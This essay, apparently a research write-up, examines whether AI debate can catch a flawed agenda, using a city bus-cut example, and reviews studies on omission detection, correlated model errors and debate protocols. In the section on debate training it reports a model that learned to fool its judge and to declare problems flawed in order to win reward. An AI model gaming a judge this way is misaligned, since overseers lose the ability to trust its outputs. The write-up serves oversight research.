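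Another kind of rewording changes what happens if nobody acts. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a friend who could put down a badly injured deer. In one version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the question is whether to give it. In the other, the friend will go ahead unless somebody intervenes, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" to both questions leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so it is favoring inaction rather than a particular outcome for the deer.

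Eight models answered 218 such pairs and chose inaction in both versions between 6% and 55% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it chose to act in both versions 23% of the time, which is just as inconsistent. Lee and colleagues had picked scenarios on which ethical theories disagreed, and on these the models chose inaction in both versions 30% of the time on average, compared with 17% in a random selection from the full collection. Larger models in the same family did better, and most of the eight are now well behind the best available, so current models may be less prone to this.

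*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that surface changes to everyday dilemmas had limited effect on whom models blamed. Telling the story from another person's point of view had a larger effect, as did asking for the verdict before the explanation instead of after. Verdicts changed mainly in cases that were already close.

Assigning sides gives debaters some protection against these effects. A copy assigned to defend keeping route B will do so whether the question is "Should the city cut route B?" or "Route B's contract is ending; should the city renew it?" The model that prepares the debate has no assigned side. If it screens plans by asking itself one of these questions and tends to prefer inaction, it would keep route B under the first wording and drop it under the second. The debaters would then receive a shortlist that depended on the wording.

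The city could have the model screen its plans under both wordings and compare the answers. That would catch a preference for inaction, but not a mistake that both wordings share. If both told the model to count riders, the model could answer consistently and still favour cutting route A.

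## Whether a copy of the same model would notice what is missing

Suppose the city lets either debater say that the shortlist leaves out a better plan, and rewards a debater more for being right about this than for winning the argument over A and B. (Setting such a reward is a separate problem.) The judge will still hear about the daytime route only if one of the debaters thinks of it.

For an omission to surface, the rules must allow a debater to raise it, the reward must make raising it worthwhile, the debater must notice it, and the judge must recognise that it matters. The chance of all four is the product of the chance of each one given those before it. If the rules and reward are in place, the debater notices the omission 10% of the time, and the judge recognises its importance in 90% of those cases, it will surface 9% of the time. A perfect judge would raise that only to 10%, while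 a debater that noticed the omission half the time would raise it to 45%.

### Looking for something that nobody has named

A model assigned a side knows what to look for. For example, a copy that has to defend keeping route B can look for anything that supports B, even if it thinks B should be dropped. Being told that the shortlist may be missing something doesn't give it anything specific to look for.

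*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise account of the difference between judging items and listing them. It describes a reviewer who can tell perfectly whether any item belongs on a list, but who can check only the items it names. Suppose the bus shortlist contains A and B, and the missing plan is either the daytime route or higher parking charges. Checking A and B gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show which plan is missing. If the reviewer knew that the list should have three entries, it would know that a plan was missing but not which one. The argument applies to people as much as to models. Reviewers may still think of new items, but somebody has to think of the missing one before checking can help.

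A copy would use the same values to look for missing items as the model used to produce the list. In the earlier example, the model chose ten of 40 questions, all about daytime travel. If a copy gives night travellers 5% of their proper weight and suggests missing questions in order of importance, it will suggest all 22 remaining daytime questions before the first night one. A copy that gives them 40% would reach a night question by its third suggestion. Both models would have submitted the same ten questions, so the city couldn't tell from the agenda whether inviting objections would help.

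### Why the model left it out

The model may not know about the missing consideration. If nothing in its training or the city's data shows that the hospital's late shift ends after the last daytime bus, a second copy won't know it either.

It may instead have information about the shift but rate it as minor, which is the fault in the bus model. Such a model would describe the problem accurately if asked, then leave it off the list again. Asking helps only if someone else decides how much the answer matters.

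The model may instead give night travellers full weight once somebody mentions them, but not think of them unprompted. This is easy to fix, because a standing question such as "Who would have no other way home?" would be enough to prompt it.

The city could try to tell these cases apart by asking the model who would lose from the plan, and then asking specifically about night travellers. If the model leaves them out of its first answer but treats them properly in the second, it probably needs only a prompt. If it mentions them but still gives them little weight, a prompt won't be enough.

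There is some evidence that models do well at identifying what matters in a case when asked to. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distractions such as unrelated stories and old chat histories. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same. But the features were in the text, and the models were told to look for them. The test also measured consistency, so a model that overlooked the same feature both times would have passed.

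### Tests of whether models notice omissions

In the simplest tests, a model sees a complete document and a shortened one and has to say what is missing. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, then asked 14 models to list the missing lines. The best model averaged 71 out of 100 on the F1 score, which falls when a model overlooks a missing line or lists one that was not removed.

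Fu and colleagues also had three of the models look for lines that had been added to poems. The models scored about 99 on this task, but between 30 and 74 when looking for missing lines. When the researchers marked each gap with the words "missing line", the three models' average scores rose by 16 to 22 points. The researchers suggest that the attention mechanism, which lets a model refer back to earlier text, has nothing to refer to where a line is absent.

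These were models from early 2025, and a short program could solve the task, so current models may do far better. But a debater has a harder task, because it has no complete agenda to compare with the one it received.

Chen and colleagues tested models as reviewers on 240 lists of words that share a meaning. They added two wrong words to one version of each list and removed two right words from another. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, caught 71% and 86% of the added words but restored only 10% and 15% of the removed ones. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions to each list that was already complete.

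A stronger model, GPT-5.1, had a similar problem on an easier task. It reviewed selections from 15 words under a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", with all 15 words in view. It restored 64% of the missing words but also proposed additions to 54% of the complete selections, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clear for wrongly included words, where it caught 94% of them and proposed removals from 64% of the correct selections. A debater could likewise claim many omissions because it has been told to look for them.

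*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gave model judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it. Some notes lacked a fact from the consultation, and others contained an added or altered one. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. These figures count ties as half, so guessing would give 50%.

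Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That study used patient messages, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the difference in how often omissions and other errors are caught may be specific to models.

These experiments show that spotting a gap can be hard even when the source contains the answer. A debater looking for an overlooked group of passengers has no such source unless somebody supplies one. None of the experiments asked a model what was missing from an agenda written by a copy of itself.

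### How alike models' mistakes and ideas are

To notice what is missing, even a debater that is good at spotting gaps has to think of something the first copy did not. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may produce more correlated work than people do. Most of the evidence compares different models, which have less in common than two copies of the same model do.

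*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend across 130 models, based on comparisons between models from different developers.

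Random choice is a weak baseline, since people would also be drawn to an attractive wrong answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models' forecasting errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Correlated mistakes make voting a poor way to find an omission. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A debate over an agenda doesn't need a majority, because one debater that names the daytime route is enough if the judge can see that it is right.

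In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 questions that have many good answers, 50 times each. They measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where responses to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. A single model's responses to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

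In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this overstates the problem. They found that pairs of responses with clearly different ideas still scored about 0.7 for similarity if they answered the same question, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Some of the effect remains, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. But without a sample of human answers, nobody can say whether models are less varied than people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the responses compared it to a river, a comparison that has long been popular among people too.

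Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models' explanations of 1,618 everyday moral dilemmas with those of people on an online forum in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They sorted the values in the explanations into 60 groups, such as autonomy, honesty and care. Each side's ten most common values made up 81.6% of all mentions by models and 35.2% of mentions by people. Nine of the ten were the same in both lists, so the models mostly raised values that people often raise and rarely raised less common ones.

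This evidence is the closest to the bus case because it concerns which considerations come up at all. However, it compares a few models with a large crowd, and a single city official might also rely on a handful of values. A copy could therefore do no worse than one human reviewer and still miss much of what a public consultation would raise.

### Assigning a copy to disagree

If copies tend to agree, the organiser could assign one of them to argue that the agenda is incomplete. Experiments by Carro and colleagues offer some guidance on how well that copy would argue the case. The researchers started with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 that four models answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated both sides before a weaker judge.

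The judge found arguments against the models' own beliefs less persuasive, but a second model rated those arguments as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the opponent.

The difference in persuasiveness may partly reflect the judge's own opinions. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, arguments against those beliefs would lose more often even when they were equally good. That would hurt a copy that did find the missing plan, since a judge with similar values might not see why the plan mattered.

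The debaters in this study always knew which position to defend. A copy told to argue that something is missing would still have to work out what. The results therefore suggest that the copy could make a decent case for the daytime route once it had thought of that option, but they don't suggest that it would think of it.

Research on human groups suggests that the form of the assignment matters. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared two ways of organising disagreement. In devil's advocacy, some members criticise a recommendation, while in dialectical inquiry they build a competing one on different assumptions. Both methods led to better recommendations than seeking agreement, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy.

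The same contrast could apply to a model. A copy told to criticise the plan to cut route B might list the drawbacks of cutting B. A copy told to save the money without cutting any night service would soon consider changing the daytime timetable. But somebody has to choose which assumption to reverse. "The city must cut a night route" is easy to find because it is in the question. The low weight given to night travellers is harder to find because it may not be written down anywhere.

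Sincerity also seems to matter among people. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a person who really held a minority view led others to more and better solutions than someone playing devil's advocate. Some of this effect may come from how listeners respond to a sincere speaker, and there is little reason to assume a model judge would respond the same way.

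Sincere dissenters often differ from the majority in experience as well as opinion. A night nurse on a transport committee knows things her colleagues don't, but a copy playing a night nurse knows only what the original model knew. Copies may be better suited to dissenting in one respect, because developers need not worry about resentment between them. People in Schweiger and colleagues' consensus groups were happier with their groups than people who had to argue.

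### Drawing out what the model does not volunteer

The best counterargument is that a model can produce more than its first answer contains. Different prompts, roles and repeated attempts might bring out the missing plan, even if every attempt comes from the same weights.

Repeated attempts help if the plan comes up at least occasionally. If each attempt has probability p of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts does so is

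1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of finding the plan, 20 attempts would find it 64% of the time and 50 attempts 92% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, 50 attempts would find it only 5% of the time. If the model lacks the consideration, the chance is zero, however many attempts it makes.

Someone also has to pick the good suggestion from the rest. Chen and colleagues had models make a list ten times, pool the results and check each item. The pooled lists contained at most 55% of the right items, and after the models filtered them, they were no better overall than a single attempt. The models had trouble judging their own near misses.

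Asking for several ideas at once may work better than asking again for one. In Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphor test, models compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in responses that offered more than one metaphor. They also tried prompts that asked for originality or told the model to avoid what most models would say. The strongest prompt reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the prompts mainly spread the responses more evenly across ideas.

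Telling a model whose perspective to take has produced mixed results. When Russo and colleagues gave models the ages and genders of forum users, the models' verdicts came no closer to people's than they did with the best ordinary prompts. Prompts that listed values people often raised on the topic worked better, increasing the variety of values in the models' explanations by 13%. But those lists came from people, so the gain doesn't show that a model could have found the values unaided.

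The clearest improvements come from breaking the question "What is missing?" into a series of smaller checks. Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note helped Fox and colleagues' judges find omissions, though they still missed most of them. One version of this method flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 3% of the complete ones, and another flagged 37% and 6%. Rewording the question or taking several votes did not make the judges useful for finding omissions.

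Reasoning before answering can have a similar effect. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason about which of 15 words fitted a simple rule, its score for listing them rose from 0.67 to 0.98, about what it scored when it judged the words one by one. On the harder task of writing tests for computer programs, where no simple rule determines what to include, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.1.

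For the bus plan, then, "Go through every hour of the week and say who would be unable to get home" is a better prompt than "Have we forgotten anyone?" It would probably help a model that had overlooked night travellers. A model that gives them little weight could answer for every hour and still recommend cutting their bus. If it wrote the prompts itself, it might leave out the hours before seven in the morning. This is one reason to take some questions from other models or from people.

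The city could test its own model before relying on it. It could take an old plan that left out a group of passengers who later complained, remove the complaints from the record, and ask 50 copies of the model to list what the plan overlooked. If some copies named the group without a hint, rewarding debaters for raising omissions might work. If they named it only when asked about late shifts, the city would know which question to add.

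## What debate experiments have measured

Most published debate experiments have measured how often a judge picks the right answer to a question that the researchers supplied. This is narrower than testing whether copies of a model notice an omission in an old bus plan. What the published results imply about a badly set agenda depends on who chose the question, the options and the sides, and on what counted as correct.

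### Early experiments

The first experiments with language models mostly used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long articles. Debaters could read and quote the article, but the judge couldn't see it. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped judges when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 took their place. The following year, Khan and colleagues got good results with language models as debaters.

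In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates of this kind, and judges became more accurate. They told the judge that the question had "a single correct answer" and asked it to name a winner with at least 50% confidence, so a judge that thought both answers were bad had no way to report it.

### When the debater picks the wrong side

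In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters could read, five had no hidden material and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one combined text with images. They cut multiple-choice questions down to the right answer and one random wrong answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and that model and three weaker ones served as judges.

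The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. When they assigned the sides, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Consultancy is a weak baseline, though, because they made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge who answered alone, debate clearly helped only on tasks where the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, and it didn't help the weakest judge on those either. On the five tasks without a hidden article, debate made little or no difference to the accuracy of the two middling judges and made the strongest and weakest judges less accurate.

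Kenton and colleagues also studied what happens when a debater picks its own side, reusing the existing debates. They asked the model each question directly and took its reply as the side it would have picked. They then treated the copy defending that answer as the one that had chosen its side. The model picked the right answer for 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. Overall, it picked the wrong answer on roughly 185 of the 1,152 questions.

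On those questions, a judge who heard only the mistaken model usually believed it. A judge who also heard an opponent found the right answer much more often, though less often than when the model had picked correctly. But the opponent also sometimes talked the judge out of a right answer.

This is good evidence that an opponent can help a judge catch a model's own mistake. But the result depends on each pair having been built with exactly one right answer, so that a model that picked the wrong one left the right one to its opponent. In the bus debate, by contrast, an advocate that wrongly prefers cutting route A leaves its opponent to argue for cutting route B, and neither argues for the daytime plan.

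### Experiments from 2026

More recent experiments have given models more freedom over their answers. Elasky and colleagues let a critic agree or disagree with another model's solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A solution counted as correct if it passed hidden tests or exactly matched the known solution. They tried five pairings of stronger debaters with a weaker judge and scored how well the judge recognised both correct and incorrect solutions.

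Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 percentage points in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In one pairing, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions, and to 3.3 when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

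In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of expert models answer difficult benchmark questions independently, then kept the 620 questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each model had to keep defending its first answer. In the researchers' proposed alternative, the models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds.

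| What the judge saw | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Picking between the two experts at random would have been right half the time, so the debates did not help these judges choose. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more than any of the methods, though a judge wouldn't necessarily know which model was better. The judges were small models, and the one somewhat stronger judge in the study did slightly better with debate.

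The models resolved their disagreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges then accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Such a judge offers almost no protection against a mistake that both models share. The study couldn't measure how much this matters when both models start out wrong in the same way, as two copies of the bus model would, because its selection rule removed every such question.

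*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used people as judges, with 507 participants across five experimental conditions. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. They took the true statements from reliable sources but didn't have experts check them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the assigned statements. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve after consultancy. Accuracy started low because the researchers wrote plausible false statements and recruited about half of the judges from people with a mistaken belief about the topic. Results for AI judges were mixed, and the accuracy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

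### Training and objections to the question

Of the experiments described so far, only the one by Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. In one version, the judge saw only the model's solution. In another, a copy of the model first criticised the solution and received a higher reward the more often the judge rejected that solution. The researchers used an answer key to measure accuracy, but not for training in either version.

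Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the answer key. The critic helped more later in training. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

Both versions also produced objections to the questions. Without a critic, one trick the model learned was to declare a problem flawed, which could earn a high reward for a wrong answer. The critic learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This sometimes swayed a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Since the problems had definite answers, most of these objections were probably unfounded. The results are therefore some evidence of whether a judge can resist a bad objection, but very little evidence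 of whether it would accept a good one.

Elasky and colleagues found many flawed questions. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges who read debates accepted 90% of the solutions that the benchmark marked wrong, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the solution. Flaws in the benchmark caused much of the problem. One task asked for a series of dates that included the start and end of a range. From 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that produced ten, the judge agreed with them, and the test marked the code wrong.

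The researchers had other models review the debate transcripts alongside the instructions and tests. These reviewers found problems in 646 of the tasks, most often instructions with more than one reasonable reading. They also independently found nine of ten bugs that users had reported.

A debate can contain evidence of a bad question even when the verdict doesn't reveal it, provided somebody reads the transcript looking for it. But these flaws affected which code counted as correct, so debaters had a reason to argue about them. Reviewers reading a debate on "Should route A or route B be cut?" might find nothing wrong with the question, because it is clear and has a right answer.

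### When a model writes the question

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used debates between language models to rank them by ability. The researchers chose eight categories, such as coding and roleplay, and a language model wrote five questions in each for every pair of competitors. The two competitors answered, criticised each other and asked follow-up questions, and a committee of models picked the winner. The resulting ranking of 15 models had a 92% correlation with one based on human votes.

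This shows that a model can write questions that separate stronger models from weaker ones. The questions can do this without covering everything that matters, just as an exam could rank city planners correctly without mentioning night buses. The follow-up questions can also miss what matters, because a debater chooses them to expose an opponent's weaknesses and gains even from a trivial question that the opponent can't answer.

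Some research systems also choose the options. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a system that generates hypotheses for a research goal and ranks them in a tournament, using debates of several rounds to compare the leading ones. It then creates new hypotheses inspired by the leading ones. Scientists can add their own reviews and use them to point out a neglected idea.

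*CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a system that compares hypotheses in pairs, without a debate, and picks four per round to test on patient data. These tests can show whether the data support a chosen hypothesis, but not whether a rejected one would have been more useful. Also testing a random sample of the rejected hypotheses would give some idea of how much was lost by rejecting them.

The table summarises who made each choice in the debate experiments.

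| Experiment | Question | Options | Sides | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues; Arnesen and colleagues | Existing dataset | Two answers from the dataset | Researchers | The dataset's answer |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Existing datasets | The right answer and one wrong one | Researchers, or one debater in the re-sorted results | The datasets' answers |
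| Elasky and colleagues | Existing benchmarks | One model's own solution | The critic agrees or disagrees | Hidden tests or an exact match |
| Jiang, Chen and colleagues | Existing benchmarks | The two models' first answers | Each model keeps its own answer | The benchmarks' answers |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026 | Existing dataset | One model's own solution | The reward favours a critic who opposes | The answer key |
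| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | The researchers' sources |
| Zhao and colleagues | A model, within fixed categories | Each competitor's own answer | Each defends its own answer | Agreement with a human ranking of models |

None of these experiments compared decisions on a model's agenda with decisions on an independent one.

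### What accuracy on fixed questions can show

A judge's accuracy can be just as high when the questions leave out something important, as in the ten debates about the bus cuts. The accuracy measured in these experiments, whether high or disappointing, therefore neither refutes nor supports the worry about question selection.

The same caution applies to debaters' behavior. If they seldom objected to a question in these experiments, that may be because most of the questions were sound. The lack of objections would be informative only if researchers had planted bad questions among the good ones.

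### Why researchers fix the questions

The researchers had good reason to choose this design, because measuring accuracy requires a right answer, and the easiest way to get one is to use a question whose answer somebody already knows. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* explains that politically polarised topics often lack such an answer. A debate on one of them might change people's minds, but nobody could tell whether their judgement had improved.

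*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) describes a debate experiment on questions without agreed answers. Two copies of a model argue for opposing positions, and a third copy, the judge, picks the better case or declares a tie. The tie option lets the judge avoid a forced choice, but the judge still can't choose a position that neither debater defended.

Fixed questions also make comparisons between oversight methods fair. Otherwise, a method could look better simply because its questions were easier. It also makes sense to test whether judges can recognise the right answer before testing whether debate can do more, since well-chosen questions are of little use to a judge who then picks the wrong answer.

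But these reasons don't rule out measuring question selection. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues list value judgements among the tasks where debate is most needed, but acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such judgements. Researchers could keep the decision a city has to make the same, instead of the question, and let different agendas lead to that decision.

### An experiment that would measure the gap

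Such an experiment needs decisions whose value the researchers can calculate. In a simulated city, for example, a program could store every resident's journeys and calculate the harm from any change to the buses, including one the researchers hadn't thought of.

The researchers would train one version of a model to give night travellers a twentieth of their proper weight and leave another version unaltered. To check that the training had worked, they could have the altered model choose between pairs of plans and estimate the weight from its choices. Both versions would then receive the same description of each city and write a question with two options. People who hadn't seen either version's questions would write their own for a random sample of cities. The same judge would decide every debate.

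| Who sets the agenda | Who debates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model | Altered copies | Measures the loss when the same error affects the agenda and both debaters |
| Unaltered model | Altered copies | Shows how much of the loss comes from the error's effect on the agenda |
| People | Altered copies | Shows whether even the unaltered model's agendas leave out good plans |
| Altered model | Unaltered copies | Shows whether debaters with the right weight would name a missing plan |

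For each city, the researchers would record:

- the value of the best plan they can find, of the better plan on the shortlist and of the plan the judge chose
- whether the judge chose the better of the two plans
- whether either debater mentioned a better plan that was missing
- the weight that the altered model gives to night travellers, before and after the debates.

The selection loss and the answer loss could be calculated directly from the three values. With the earlier bus figures, the altered model would offer the two night routes, and a judge who is right 90% of the time would make decisions worth 67 points on average. The unaltered model would offer cutting route B or thinning the daytime service, and the same judge's decisions would average 92.5 points. The judge's accuracy would be 90% in both sets of debates, although the decisions from the unaltered model's options would be worth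 25.5 points more to the city.

Real differences would probably be smaller. If the difference between the two agendas had a standard deviation of 30 points across cities, the researchers would need about 280 cities to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points at the 5% significance level.

The result would count against the worry if the altered model's agendas led to decisions about as good as the unaltered model's, even though it still undervalued night travellers when asked directly. Without the direct questions, similar decisions might only mean that the error had disappeared. The researchers should also decide beforehand the largest loss they would ignore. Ruling out an average loss of more than 2 points, with the same 80% chance of success and assuming no real loss, would take about 1,760 cities, which is feasible in a simulation.

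They could then repeat the experiment while training the model on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did something similar with a model they had told to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, probably because it was easier to win with correct solutions. In the bus experiment, training should likewise improve the arguments, but the model wouldn't lose any debates because of a bad agenda. If the agendas improved anyway, that would be evidence against the argument that debate rewards give a model no reason to ask better questions.

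A planted error may be cruder than one a model picks up in ordinary training, so the size of the loss might not carry over to real systems. But if altered copies often named the missing daytime plan in the debate transcripts, even though the judge couldn't choose it, the city might be able to recover much of the loss by changing the rules of the debate.

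## Letting debaters challenge the question

The original debate proposal already gives debaters ways to avoid answering the question as posed. These address some faults in a question, but not the one in the bus debate.

### What the original rules allow

Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance, provided it can show that the ignorance is justified. Suppose two debaters argue about who would win a board game, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice says the game will run too long to settle. They then play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he refutes her. Otherwise, she has proved her point. Without this burden of proof, debaters could plead ignorance on every question. Irving and colleagues add that developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but might not notice if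 they did so too rarely.

In the bus debate, a plea of ignorance would rightly fail, because cutting route B is clearly better than cutting route A and the judge can find that answer. The plea is meant for questions that are too hard, whereas this question leaves out a better plan. Even if the plea succeeded, the city would learn only that it can't yet choose between A and B.

The judge may also punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if the debate then never answers the original question. Suppose the advocate of cutting A tells the judge that the city must lose a night route. Its opponent could win by pointing to the daytime timetable. But the rule applies only to what debaters say, and the question, which neither of them wrote, already contains the assumption. A debater can therefore avoid this risk by never stating it.

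Irving and his co-authors mention another move, for debates about simulations that involve chance. If Alice shows a simulated year in which few people use the night buses, Bob can show an equally plausible year that favours a different plan. This suggests that a single simulated year can't settle what the city should do. They warn that a dishonest debater could use the same move against a reasonable forecast.

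*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 that dealt with framing more directly. The rules let debaters argue about which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round, to stop a dishonest debater from framing the debate with misleading claims. A debater can therefore set aside its opponent's framing, but not the round's questions and answers.

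*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a more recent protocol in which each challenger has to say what kind of attack it is making and choose a strategy from a list. The strategies include questioning an assumption, arguing that a definition is too narrow and showing that a position does disproportionate harm to particular people. The list could prompt a debater to think of night travellers when it otherwise wouldn't. But the attacks are aimed at a position, and both positions in the bus debate harm night travellers. Each advocate could argue that the other's position would leave them stranded, and the judge would still have to choose A or B.

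### Three changes to the rules

An organiser could let debaters add an option or replace the question, or could hold a separate debate about whether the question was the right one. In the table, b is the reward for a challenge the judge upholds and c is the penalty for one the judge rejects.

| Change | What the debaters and judge receive | Steps | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an option | The question, the two assigned answers and the conditions that any plan must meet | Each debater may include one new plan in its opening statement. The other debater attacks it, and the judge decides whether it beats both assigned answers. | The proposer gains b or loses c |
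| Replace the question | The question and the decision that its answer will inform | Before the organiser assigns sides, either copy may propose one replacement, and the other may defend the original. The judge picks one, and the organiser then assigns sides on it. | The proposer gains b or loses c |
| Hold a separate debate | The question, options and criteria, and a list of the plans the model dropped | The organiser assigns one copy to defend the question and another to attack it. If the attack succeeds, the question goes back for revision. | The winner gains what the loser loses |

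Letting debaters add an option is the simplest repair for the bus debate, because either advocate could then propose the daytime plan. The new plan has to come in the opening statement, or a debater could hold it back until its opponent had no turn left to reply. It also has to be specific enough to attack. "Find the savings elsewhere" sounds better than stranding hospital cleaners, but an opponent can't challenge its costs because it doesn't say what would be cut.

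*Risk Agoras* (2013), which sets out formal rules for scientific argument, contains a precedent for such a requirement. A participant may contest another's claim, but if anyone queries the challenge, the challenger must immediately offer an alternative, either by proposing a different rating of how firmly the claim holds or by asserting the opposite claim more strongly. A similar rule for the bus debate would stop a debater from saying that both options are bad without offering another. It would also silence a debater who rightly suspected that the shortlist was incomplete but couldn't yet say what was missing.

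Adding an option doesn't help if the question uses the wrong measure, as "Which night cut affects the fewest riders?" did. Changing it to "Which night cut does the least harm?" would raise the value of the correct answer from 40 points to 70 without adding any plan. A question that didn't assume a night cut could raise it to 95.

Debaters have to propose questions before the coin toss assigns their sides, because a debater who already knew its side could propose whichever question made that side easiest to defend. The judge also has to compare two questions without knowing their answers. For example, "Could a daytime service run less often?" is a valuable question only because the answer turns out to be a plan that does 5 points of harm, and a judge who expected 40 points would keep the original question. The proposer could solve this by attaching its answer, but the proposal would then be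 much like an added option.

A replacement question can also be worse than the original. The city may need to choose between routes A and B because both contracts end next week, and a debater could persuade the judge to replace that choice with a question that sounds more important. Requiring every replacement to inform the same decision limits this, but it leaves a good deal of control with whoever described the decision.

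A separate debate doesn't rely on anyone volunteering an objection, since the organiser assigns a copy to make one. But this copy has to attack every question, including the good ones. Suppose one question in ten has a serious flaw, and the attacker finds 10% of these flaws. When it finds nothing, it invents an objection. The judge upholds 90% of real objections and 10% of invented ones. In 1,000 debates, the judge would then uphold 9 real objections and 99 invented ones, so only one in twelve of the questions sent back would be returned for a real flaw. If the attacker found half of the flaws, that share would rise to about one in three. The organiser would also have to run a second debate for each question, though it could do so for only a random sample.

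### When a challenge pays

The two voluntary rules need a reward for challenging, because a debater could spend the same turn arguing for its own side. But if an upheld challenge won the whole debate and a rejected one lost it, the judge would hear mostly weak challenges from debaters who expected to lose. An advocate of cutting B who expects to win 90% of the time should challenge only if the challenge is more than 90% likely to succeed, while the advocate of cutting A, who expects to win 10% of the time, should challenge whenever the chance of success is above 10%.

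It is better to score the challenge separately and leave the contest between A and B as it was. If a challenge succeeds with probability s, its expected reward is

s · b − (1 − s) · c

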